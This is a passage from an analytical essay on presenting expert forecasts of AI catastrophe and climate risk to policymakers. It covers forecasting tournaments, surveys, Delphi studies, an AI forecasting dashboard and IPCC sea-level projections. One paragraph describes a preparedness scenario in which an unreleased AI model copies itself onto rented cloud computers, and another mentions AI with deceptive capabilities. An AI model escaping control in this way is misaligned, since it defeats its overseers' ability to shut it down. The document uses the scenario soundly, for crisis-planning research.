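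Lohn uses this to reinterpret the 250-fold gap between the "sceptics" and the "concerned" in the Forecasting Research Institute's debates. Both groups could have had the same 0.05% Belief in catastrophe. The sceptics would get their 0.1% probability from $[0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]$, and the concerned would get their 25% from $[0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]$. They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much is unknown. Lohn doesn't think this happened, because the groups' written arguments suggest that their Beliefs differed too, but nobody asked the questions that would have distinguished the two explanations.

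A serious weakness of the formula for $p$ is that it ignores $I$. An expert with very little evidence for catastrophe and none against it, $[0.001, 0, 0.999]$, would get a probability of 100%. For the view $[0.001, 0.003, 0.996]$, Lohn's formula gives 25%, but splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes gives about 50%. When ignorance is that large, the probability depends almost entirely on the rule for handling it.

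Lohn concedes a similar problem with combining experts' estimates. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they leave the remaining 85% and 80% unassigned because they don't know, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If they instead assign those remainders to no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both measures, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. He calls this variation an important shortcoming.

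He also accepts that Belief and Plausibility still try to "quantify the unknowable", and that experts have had less practice estimating them than estimating probabilities. He mainly wants clearer communication, and most of the benefit comes without any arithmetic. He wants policymakers to respond to an expert's probability by asking how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

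### What the short-range forecasts got wrong

If p(doom) estimates contain real information, people who predict AI's near future well might also judge its long-term dangers better. The 2022 tournament partly tests this, because its participants also made forecasts about the next few years. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the 169 participants' forecasts with the outcomes of 38 questions.

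Both groups underestimated AI. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
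| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, they would together favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But they all reflect the same rapid progress, so the evidence is much weaker than that.

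An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the site Hypermind underestimated progress the most, and their forecasts were still too low in the second year, when those of machine learning researchers had improved. The crowd on Metaculus did better than the superforecasters in the first year.

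These results undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 claim that anyone who uses the tournament's estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because forecasting specialists usually beat subject experts. The superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and the superforecasters did worse on AI.

But the tournament also supports their main argument. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so a minister can't use the accuracy scores to choose between 0.38% and 3%. The test is weak because many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, but nobody has a better one for forecasts of extinction.

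A forecaster can also underestimate the speed of AI progress without underestimating the danger by much. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 0.76% chance of causing extinction if it did. If she becomes certain that it will arrive, her estimate only doubles, to 0.76%. Starting from the same 0.38%, that certainty would bring her to the AI experts' 3% only if she had originally put the chance of arrival at about 13%. Unless her figure was near that low, most of the gap comes from what she thinks powerful AI would do, which the mathematics and reading benchmarks didn't test.

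## The case for reporting the whole spread

Some people think researchers need not choose between central estimates and worst cases. A researcher can give a minister the median, the extremes and the experts' reasons for disagreeing, and let her decide how cautious to be. Socolow wanted something similar when he asked the IPCC to disclose its authors' disagreements.

### How many experts say what

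The full range of answers is easy to report but not very informative. It depends only on the highest and lowest answers, and it can only widen as more people reply. In the 2023 survey, it ran from 0% to 100%. The range of the middle half or middle 90% of answers is more stable because one more extreme answer hardly changes it.

Even a stable range doesn't show how opinions are distributed within it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's debates, 0.12% and 20% were the medians of two opposing groups, but a reader who sees only "between 0.12% and 20%" might think the experts were spread evenly between those figures. Giving the share of experts at each level avoids this confusion. Among the safety leaders polled in 2026, for example, about a quarter answered 14% or less and another quarter answered 50% or more.

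One person's estimates can vary as much as a panel's. In the forecasting group Samotsvety's notes on possible precursors of existential risk (2024), one forecaster says their estimate swings between 0.2% and 20%, and wonders about taking a geometric average of several answers. That would give about 2%, and anyone who saw only that number would think the forecaster was far more certain than they are.

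### Starting from what to avoid

In *Climate Change: A Risk Assessment*, King, Schrag and colleagues (2015) first asked what people would most want to avoid, then how likely it was and how that likelihood would change over time. Insurers and security planners often work in this order, while most forecasters ask what is likely to happen and then how bad it would be. The British Foreign Office commissioned the work, and David King was the foreign secretary's special representative for climate change.

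*Climate Change: A Risk Assessment* uses three thresholds for global warming. Governments had agreed to try to stay below 2°C, the IPCC expected large risks to food supplies at 4°C, and at 7°C the heat in some regions might exceed what the human body can tolerate. On the highest emissions pathway, the chance of passing 7°C was small in 2100, rose above 50% during the 22nd century and peaked at about 65% in the 23rd. The report's policy brief gives 5°C as the most likely warming by 2100 on a high pathway. A minister who heard only that figure wouldn't know that 7°C could later become more likely than not.

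In this format, experts report

$$P(\text{harm of at least } x \text{ by date } t).$$

The probability can't rise as $x$ gets larger or fall as $t$ gets later, so an expert's answers are easy to check for consistency.

King and colleagues wanted political leaders to help choose which outcomes to avoid, because that is a value judgment, and scientists to estimate how likely those outcomes are. They also asked scientists to separate what they knew, what they didn't know and what they thought. In *Risk assessment*, the climatologist Judith Curry (2015) praised the approach and called theirs by far the best assessment of global warming she had seen, but she disputed its numbers for how much warming to expect. People can therefore agree on what to measure before they agree on the answer.

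One contributor, Trevor Maynard of the insurance market Lloyd's of London, used a story to warn against averaging models' predictions. Three people who can't swim want to wade across a river, and ask an adviser whether the water is ever over their heads. The adviser has three models. One puts the deep water near the west bank, another in the middle and the third near the east bank. Suppose each model predicts 3 metres at its deep spot and 1 metre at the other two. The average is then about 1.7 metres at all three spots, so a person 1.8 metres tall who relied on it would set off and drown, even though every model predicted water over their head.

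Averaging can hide AI dangers in the same way. Suppose three experts each think a catastrophe is 30% likely, but one expects it to come from engineered viruses, one from loss of control over AI and one from a war between states racing to build it. If each gives the other two causes no chance, the average for each cause is 10%. A government that acts only on dangers above 15% would ignore all three.

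### Deadlines, conditions and policies

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, using questions that combine thresholds with deadlines. In the May and June 2026 round, described in its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it asked for the chance that AI would drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%.

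It also asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and how the risk depends on the speed of AI progress. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant. If it is rapid, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | No condition | Rapid progress |
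|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

A figure of 5% could mean the unconditional risk by 2100, or the risk by 2050 if progress is rapid. All the figures are also medians, so the table doesn't show how much the experts disagreed.

Attaching conditions to a forecast can also make it more useful to people who set rules for AI. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median forecast from 46 biology and biosecurity experts was a 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Developers can test for those abilities before they release a model.

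Ministers would learn most from forecasts that depend on policy, but these are easy to misread. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, explains that a conditional forecast doesn't show what causes what. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe, and a pause in development would halve the risk in either case:

| | Chance of a pause | Risk with a pause | Risk without a pause |
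|---|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| AI is fairly safe | 10% | 1% | 2% |

The risk given a pause is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8 \times 20\% + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 1\%}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 18\%,$$

and the same calculation gives about 9% without one. Pausing looks as if it doubles the risk, because governments mostly pause when AI is dangerous. To avoid this, researchers should ask experts how the risk would change if a government paused development tomorrow and everything else stayed as it is.

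### Storylines without probabilities

Scientists can sometimes describe how a disaster would unfold without being able to say how likely it is. The IPCC's sixth assessment gave more attention to "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes", which it defines as severe outcomes whose probability is low or not well known. It described some of them in storylines, which are physically consistent accounts of what could happen. Its technical summary, for example, has a box on storylines of very high warming. When the IPCC wrote in 2007 that high climate sensitivity could not be excluded, readers learned only that it was possible, whereas a storyline would also have described what it would be like.

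Authors can show the middle and the extremes together. One IPCC figure shows the risks to threatened ecosystems at the low end, median and high end of projected warming. The IPCC has continued this work, and in November 2025 it co-sponsored a workshop in Paris on high-impact events and tipping points (IPCC progress report, 2026).

The label "low-likelihood" would suit AI badly. It covers both outcomes that scientists consider improbable and outcomes whose probability they don't know. Irving thinks extinction is as likely as not, but a reader who saw it under that label would think experts had agreed it was unlikely.

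Storylines can help governments prepare even if nobody agrees on the odds. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, imagine an unreleased AI model copying itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials can then ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and whether anyone has the legal power to shut the computers down. Planning only for the most likely version of a threat can leave a country exposed to others. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans didn't cover a disease like COVID-19 that people could spread without symptoms.

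In a pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated the abilities governments would need in scenarios involving loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They ranked these abilities under several decision rules, some of which gave more weight to the worst cases. Under most rules, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries were near the top. If this result holds up, a government could begin preparing before it decides how cautious to be. But they rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, and they call the data underpowered.

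The people who choose the scenarios can bias the plan. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of 15 US national planning scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of needs. To limit this bias in their own work, they fixed three yes-or-no features in advance, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations.

### Five levels of harm

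For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts spread their probability for each risk they knew about across five levels of harm it could cause in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

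The experts estimated the probability of catastrophic harm from each of the 24 risks if companies and governments continue as they are. The mean estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the risks and was highest, at 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. The mean for that risk fell to 12% when the experts assumed pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. The instructions didn't specify the precautions, so different experts may have had different policies in mind.

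"Catastrophic" here includes outcomes much milder than extinction. It covers more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a civilisation-scale intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. An expert could estimate 10% because of the risk of expensive cyberattacks that kill hardly anyone.

It would also be a mistake to add up the risks. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

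$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%.$$

But one disaster could count under several headings, and Saeri and colleagues warn that they didn't ask for the combined probability.

The Delphi results look high compared with the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. Its median expert gave a 62% chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Together these imply roughly a 15% chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave several individual risks a higher chance than that, even though a million deaths is a far higher threshold than 50. The Delphi figures are means, which a few high answers can raise, and they include intangible harms. Still, the gap is large enough that a minister shouldn't rely on either panel alone.

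The Delphi experts gave whole distributions, but the main published figures are averages of them. Readers can see how the experts divided probability among mild and severe outcomes on average, but not how much they disagreed. The 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities measures uncertainty about the mean, and individual answers could be far outside it.

### A ladder of losses

Nobody would survive to learn from a correct forecast of extinction, but people can check forecasts of smaller disasters. This is part of the appeal of the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which AI models forecast losses of increasing size. According to Harford, the losses range from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in damage to the death of a tenth of the world's population.

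In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), AI models search the web, choose sources and give brief reasons for their answers each week. The dashboard shows each model's answer and the median. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that, on 10 September, the median chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050, the four models' answers ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. All four models came from Anthropic or OpenAI, so they may share assumptions.

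AIRO also shows how much depends on how people convert money into lives. It equates 100,000 deaths with $220 billion. At that rate, the $100 billion that counts as catastrophic in the Delphi study equals about 45,000 deaths, not a million.

Forecasters can infer less about large losses from small ones than the ladder suggests. Suppose the chance of at least $x$ deaths is proportional to $x^{-a}$, and there is a 10% chance each year of an AI disaster that kills at least 1,000 people. The yearly chance of one that kills at least 800 million is then about one in 9,000 if $a = 0.5$, but one in 8 million if $a = 1$. Forecasters would need data from many disasters to tell which value was right, and even then an AI takeover might have little in common with the accidents they had counted.

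The models may also underestimate what AI will be able to do. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one. When the models on AIRO assumed faster progress than they had forecast, their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 were 1.42 times as high. If their forecasts of AI progress are too low, their estimates of the danger may be too low as well.

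### One survey, four briefings

An adviser with two sentences could accurately describe the 2023 survey in any of these ways:

| Format | Briefing | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Median | In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5%. | Many answers were far higher, and the mean was 16.2%. |
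| Worst case | AI could cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity. About one in twenty AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the chance at 70% or more. | Half answered 5% or less, and some answered 0%. |
| Spread | AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave chances of human extinction or permanent disempowerment from 0% to 100%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5%. | Why they disagree, and whose reasons are better. |
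| No number | AI researchers disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity. Nobody can at present rule it out. | Whether a typical answer is one in twenty or one in a billion. |

None of the four mentions that the question had no deadline or that only 15% of the researchers contacted took part in the survey. The spread gives the most information about opinion, but the survey's numbers alone can't explain why the researchers disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey offers one reason. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, and others were less sure.

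With that reason, two sentences can hold a median, a tail of experts' probabilities and a cause of disagreement:

Half of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI at 5% or less, but about one in twenty put it at 70% or more. Forecasters asked in 2026 about AI catastrophes disagreed partly about whether smaller disasters would make governments act in time.

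The minister can now ask what her own government would do after a smaller disaster.

### What people do with a range

People can cherry-pick from a range. An AI company could quote the researchers who said 0%, and a campaigner those who said 70%. Reporting only a central estimate doesn't prevent this, since the company could quote the median and the campaigner the mean. The best protection is to publish the share of experts who gave each figure, so that anyone can reply to the campaigner that only about one in twenty answered 70% or more. The IPCC's 2007 range for sea level, which some journalists misread, didn't include these shares.

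Busy readers may also remember only one number. If a minister remembers "0% to 70%" as its midpoint, she will think the risk is 35%, seven times the median. An adviser can put one number first, but then has to choose between the median and the mean. That choice matters in the earlier example, where a pause in AI development was worthwhile if the risk was above 6%, because the survey's median is below 6% and its mean is well above it. Reporting the spread makes this problem visible but doesn't entirely remove the need to choose between central estimates.

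A third worry is that readers will take a wide range to mean that experts know nothing and can be ignored. An adviser can reduce this risk by also reporting what the experts agree on. In 2022, the median AI expert's and median superforecaster's estimates of extinction risk differed eightfold, but in 2026 both groups thought a major AI-driven disaster by 2050 was more likely than not. The Delphi experts mostly agreed that developers of general-purpose AI are highly responsible for dealing with the risks.

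Part of the spread does come from ignorance, though, and hiding that ignorance would be wrong. King and colleagues point out that ignorance can itself matter to a decision, as it would to someone walking along a cliff top in thick fog. A walker who can't see the edge has good reason to slow down. AI companies that fear less careful rivals would reply that slowing down has its own dangers.

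## Whether climate assessments were too cautious

Publishing the full range of expert opinion helps a minister only if the experts publish what they really think. If they hold back their most alarming conclusions, the median and the range will both be too low, and she has no way to correct them. Some historians and scientists believe this happened in the IPCC's assessments. Unlike a forecast of extinction, the IPCC's projections, which began in 1990, can be checked against later measurements of the climate.

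### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argued that climate scientists lean towards the less alarming conclusion when the evidence is uncertain, which they called erring on the side of least drama. They proposed that scientists ask for stronger evidence before accepting a dramatic result than before accepting a mild one. This double standard should make most of their errors too reassuring, whereas equal strictness would produce errors in both directions.

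Michael Oppenheimer and his three co-authors were answering sceptics who accuse climate scientists of alarmism. They relied on other researchers' reviews of projections and outcomes rather than comparing the two themselves.

A 2007 review by Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues found that the sea had risen by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, while the IPCC's 2001 assessment had projected an average of less than 2 millimetres a year. Temperatures had risen by 0.33°C in the 16 years since 1990, which was in the upper part of the projected range. In 2009, a committee of the US National Research Council said that the IPCC's projections of emissions, temperature and sea level may have been too conservative. *The Copenhagen Diagnosis*, published the same year by an international group of scientists, found that warming had matched the IPCC's projections, but that the sea was rising about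 80% faster than projected and Arctic summer ice was shrinking far faster than in the models.

Brysse and colleagues also report exceptions. Roger Pielke Jr. found in 2008 that the IPCC's first assessment, from 1990, projected too much warming and that its median projection for sea level was too high. The next three assessments, taken together, were about right on temperature. The IPCC's claims about hurricanes were close to those of a group of ten experts with widely differing views, and if anything slightly stronger.

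Some effects were missing from the projections altogether. Frozen soils hold about 1,672 billion tonnes of carbon, more than twice as much as the atmosphere, and thawing releases some of it as greenhouse gases. In 2009, none of the IPCC's projections included these emissions. Leaving them out makes projected warming too low, whatever the scientists' motives were.

This is thinner evidence than the number of reviews suggests. *The Copenhagen Diagnosis* used much of the same data as Rahmstorf's group. Pielke found that the sea had risen faster than projected in two of the three assessments he could check. If each error were equally likely to be high or low, the chance of at least two low projections out of three would be

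$$\tfrac{3}{8} + \tfrac{1}{8} = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

so the direction of these errors tells us nothing about bias. The size of the 2001 error is better evidence, though thirteen years is a short period for judging a trend in sea level. Brysse and colleagues accept that they had only a small sample. They add that projections might lag behind a climate that responds nonlinearly, even if nobody is biased.

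### What scientists told the interviewers

Between 2008 and 2011, Brysse interviewed ozone scientists and her colleague Jessica O'Reilly interviewed researchers who study the West Antarctic ice sheet. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said scientists' own best guesses about future climate were often worse than those in the IPCC's report. He thought they held back because people stop listening to anyone who cries wolf too often. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC assessments, said each had underemphasized the more extreme possibilities.

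These remarks are more direct evidence about the hypothesis than any comparison with measurements, because they concern a gap between what scientists believed and what they published. But Shanklin and Harris were recalling other people's views, and nobody wrote down those private best guesses at the time.

Harris pointed to political attacks as one cause of the caution. The fossil fuel industry had vilified Ben Santer, the lead author of the chapter in the IPCC's 1995 assessment that attributed warming to human activity, and this made later authors more careful. Newspapers had also mocked NASA after it warned in 1992 of an Arctic ozone hole that did not appear. But attacks were concentrated in a few countries, especially the United States, while IPCC authors come from all over the world, so Brysse and colleagues also looked for causes within science.

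They think scientists value restraint and dispassion so highly that an alarming conclusion can feel unprofessional, even when it is correct. A scientist who announces one also risks her reputation among colleagues. Statistical conventions add to this caution because they limit false positives more strictly than false negatives. Established estimates serve as anchors, so it takes strong evidence to change them.

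To show that scientists can resist dramatic conclusions even when politics isn't involved, they describe the debate over what killed the dinosaurs. Many geologists resisted the idea that it was a meteorite, partly because they preferred gradual explanations. The palaeontologist Dale Russell wrote that a colleague would probably choose a theory that satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment". The example is a good one, but we know about it because the dramatic theory was eventually accepted. To tell whether scientists are too hard on dramatic theories, we would also have to count the ones they were right to reject.

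### Four options for West Antarctica

The West Antarctic ice sheet contains enough vulnerable ice to raise the sea by 3 to 6 metres over a few centuries to a few millennia. In the decade before the IPCC's 2007 assessment, scientists saw parts of it changing much faster than their models had simulated. Some experts thought this was a temporary fluctuation, but many specialists began to reconsider the ice sheet's future. The IPCC's authors had at least four options:

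1. They could use the existing models and warn readers about their flaws.
2. They could make several rough estimates and discuss how credible each one was.
3. They could leave out rapid changes in ice flow and call the result a probable lower bound.
4. They could add up the contributions they were able to calculate and assume that ice flow would stay much as it was.

They chose the fourth and published a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, with a note about what it left out. Richard Alley, one of the lead authors, said that many people had wanted the IPCC to extrapolate, but "we dug our heels in" because they didn't know enough to give an answer. Several authors later told O'Reilly that this was the best judgment they could have made with the information they had. Research on rough estimates was just emerging and had not yet been peer reviewed. Soon after the assessment came out, individual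 scientists published estimates as high as two metres.

Brysse and colleagues suggest that declining to give an estimate might be the ultimate form of under-prediction. That seems too harsh if the IPCC didn't know what the estimate should be. A better criticism is that it could have published much the same numbers under the label "probable lower bound", which needed no extra knowledge. Journalists would then have found it harder to report 0.59 metres as the most that the sea might rise.

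Brysse and colleagues suspect that the preference for less drama is stronger among scientists who must agree on a text than among those working alone. An author who wants to include a frightening number has to persuade the others, but the group can leave it out without new evidence.

### The views that scientists kept to themselves

Hansen gave the best-known account of this pressure in 2007, which he called "scientific reticence". During a lawsuit by carmakers against California, he said that sea level would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The carmakers' lawyer asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed. Hansen couldn't, although he had sensed deep concern in his conversations and emails with specialists.

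Hansen suspected that scientists benefited from being cautious. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that burning fossil fuels could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet, and Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative. After Hansen published his own paper on the effects of fossil fuels in 1981, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and criticised the paper.

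Hansen's best evidence comes from a 1989 conference, a year after he told Congress that strong greenhouse warming had begun. Scientists there told a reporter that in a secret ballot most of them would say it probably had. They were bothered that a colleague was telling Congress things they were reluctant to say themselves. In this case the private majority was right, and a policymaker who heard only public statements would have thought Hansen was nearly alone.

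That doesn't make every outspoken scientist right. To show what a nonlinear response could mean, Hansen supposed that the ice sheets would add 1 centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and that this amount would double every decade. By 2095 the total would be

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 256 = 511 \text{ cm},$$

or about five metres. If the amount doubled every twenty years instead, the total would be about half a metre. Hansen admitted that he couldn't prove his choice of ten years, but he was confident that it was far better than assuming a constant rate. He also thought a rise of several metres within about a century was nearly certain if emissions kept growing.

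Some colleagues were uncomfortable with what they saw as his impatience with scientific caution, according to a news story on BioEd Online. Researchers replying to readers on RealClimate in 2008 thought it reasonable to consider very high rates of sea-level rise, but they called the five-metre figure a hypothesis and objected to presenting it as a supported theory before anyone had tested it.

Hansen thought the IPCC's caution made its conclusions authoritative and widely accepted, and was probably unavoidable in a document that most of the world's governments must approve. He did not want the IPCC to become bolder, but he wanted the US National Academy of Sciences to publish a separate report on the ice sheets in plain language. A minister could then read the IPCC report for what nearly everyone accepts and the Academy's report for what the specialists fear.

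Oppenheimer, Oreskes, Dale Jamieson and others returned to the subject in their 2019 book *Discerning Experts*, a study of assessments of acid rain, the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet. They asked how bias can enter an assessment without fraud or intent to deceive, as Phenomenal World (2019) summarised the question. One way is through the choice of authors. To avoid appearing biased, the organisers of some ozone assessments left out leading scientists who had taken political positions. One was F. Sherwood Rowland, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on ozone chemistry.

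The book also cites the pressure to agree as a cause. *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change* (Oppenheimer, 2019) presented the book's argument to a wider audience. Oppenheimer helped write the book, the least-drama paper and the 2007 criticism of the IPCC, so we shouldn't count them as three independent findings.

### Checking the best guesses

An assessment can be too cautious in two ways. Its best guess can be too low, in which case measurements over a few decades will usually turn out worse than projected. Or its best guess can be right, but the assessment can include too little about unlikely, severe outcomes. Measurements may never reveal this second error, because those outcomes probably won't happen.

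Scientists can now check some central estimates over a longer period than Brysse and colleagues could. In 2025, Torbjörn Törnqvist and his colleagues compared satellite measurements with the sea-level projections in an IPCC assessment published in 1996. The IPCC's most likely figure was a rise of almost 8 centimetres in thirty years, and the sea rose by 9, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*.

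The IPCC's projection of total sea-level rise was only about 1 centimetre too low, partly because its errors cancelled out. It underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated the other contributions by roughly a centimetre. In 1996, scientists knew little about how warm ocean water can destabilise Antarctic ice from below, and Greenland's ice has also flowed into the sea faster than they expected.

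The IPCC's 2013 sea-level projections have matched measurements well so far. *The evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* (Slangen, Palmer and colleagues, 2022) compared them with measurements for 2007 to 2018. The rates agreed within the margins of uncertainty, both for total sea-level rise and for each contribution, including those from Antarctica and Greenland. Between 2007 and 2022, the sea rose by about 3.7 millimetres a year, slightly less than the projected 4.0.

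| IPCC assessment | Projection | Measurement | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Warming of about 0.3°C a decade | About 0.19°C a decade over 25 years | Too high |
| 1996 | Sea-level rise of almost 8 cm in 30 years | 9 cm | Slightly too low |
| 2001 | Sea-level rise of less than 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year, 1993–2006 | Too low |
| 2013 | Sea-level rise of about 4.0 mm a year, 2007–2022 | About 3.7 mm a year | Slightly too high |

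The 1990 projection assumed "business as usual" and had a range of 0.2°C to 0.5°C a decade for the 21st century, so the warming in the table is just below that range. In relative terms, the projection overestimated warming by about as much as the 2001 projection underestimated sea level rise.

Several scientists have rejected the claim that climate assessments generally underestimated climate change. In November 2019, the *New York Times* published "How Scientists Got Climate Change So Wrong", an opinion article by Eugene Linden that drew on an essay about the book *Discerning Experts*. Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence* collects scientists' reviews of the article. Alexis Berg of Harvard said that the pace of warming had matched projections made since at least the 1980s. He believed that the 1990 assessment's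 models projected too much warming, partly because they left out the cooling effect of particles in the air and assumed too many emissions. Amber Kerr of the University of California, Davis, accused Linden of picking predictions that had turned out too low. As a counterexample, she cited a 1979 guess by Hansen and others that the world would warm by about 3°C by 2035.

Berg agreed that polar ice had melted faster than early predictions suggested, but he attributed this to how little scientists then knew about it. Lauren Simkins of the University of Virginia also denied that anyone was underestimating sea-level rise on purpose, and said that researchers were still discovering processes that matter. Brysse and colleagues don't allege deliberate bias, so her first point doesn't contradict them, but her second offers an alternative to their hypothesis. If scientists know of a process but can't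 yet model it, their projections will be too low when that process speeds up melting, even if the scientists have no preference for mild conclusions.

The measurements therefore support the claim that the early projections of ice loss were too low, but not the broader claim that the IPCC's best guesses generally were. We can't tell from them whether ignorance or reticence caused the low ice projections, since both would produce the same numbers.

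### The missing tail

Measurements are much less useful for checking the tail. Suppose an assessment leaves out a disaster that has a 5% chance of happening by 2100. The disaster probably won't happen, and in 2100 people will praise the assessment for its accuracy. To check the tail, we have to look at what the assessment left out.

Later assessments dealt with rapid ice loss differently from the 2007 one:

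| IPCC assessment | Range for low emissions by 2100 | Range for very high emissions by 2100 | Rapid ice loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.18–0.59 m for all pathways | | Left out of the range |
| 2013 | 0.25–0.58 m | 0.49–0.95 m | A sentence on how much a collapse might add |
| 2021 | 0.33–0.62 m | 0.63–1.01 m | A separate set of low-confidence projections |

The entire 2021 range for very high emissions lies above the 2007 range. The two assessments used different emissions pathways and slightly different periods, but those differences can't account for most of the gap. A coastal planner who took 0.59 metres as the worst case in 2007 would have planned for too little sea-level rise.

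The ranges in the table for 2013 and 2021 are "likely" ranges, so by Socolow's method there is up to a one-in-six chance that sea level will rise above the top of the range. In 2013, the IPCC wrote that only a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could raise sea level substantially above the range this century. It had medium confidence that such a collapse would add no more than several tenths of a metre. The IPCC knew of a survey of ice-sheet experts but decided not to use it, because nobody had recorded the reasoning behind the answers.

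Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, tried to estimate the tail by asking 22 experts at two-day workshops in the United States and Britain. They gave more weight to experts who judged their own uncertainty well on test questions with known answers. For 5°C of warming by 2100, the combined median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution was 51 centimetres, with a one-in-twenty chance of more than 178. For 2°C, the figures were 26 and 81. When the expansion of warmer water and the melting of glaciers are included, total sea-level rise in the 5°C case has at least a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding two metres.

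For very high emissions, the IPCC's 2013 assessment put the ice sheets' contribution to sea level rise at 19 centimetres, with a likely range of 6 to 35. After adjusting for differences in temperature, Bamber and colleagues found that the experts' median was much higher and that the top of their likely range was 94 centimetres, almost three times the IPCC's. For low emissions, the disagreement was mostly about the tail. The two medians were only 8 centimetres apart, but the experts' upper figure was still about twice the IPCC's.

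The workshops took place five years after the 2013 assessment, and scientists had meanwhile proposed new ways for ice to collapse, so the results don't prove that experts believe worse things in private than they publish. Bamber's group found that the experts' uncertainty had grown since the earlier survey. Hansen's five metres is also far beyond what these experts considered likely, at nearly three times their one-in-twenty figure for a very warm world.

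Willy Aspinall, one of Bamber's co-authors, said in a University of Bristol press release that looking only at the likely range, as in the 2013 assessment, "may be misleading" about the true risks. In 2021, the IPCC used the new expert survey and a model of collapsing ice cliffs to add a second set of projections, in which it said it had low confidence. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* gives their 83rd-percentile rise under very high emissions as 1.61 metres, compared with 1.01 metres in the main projections. An IPCC graph shows this as a dashed line well above the shaded likely ranges, and the caption says that nobody can rule out the ice-sheet processes behind it.

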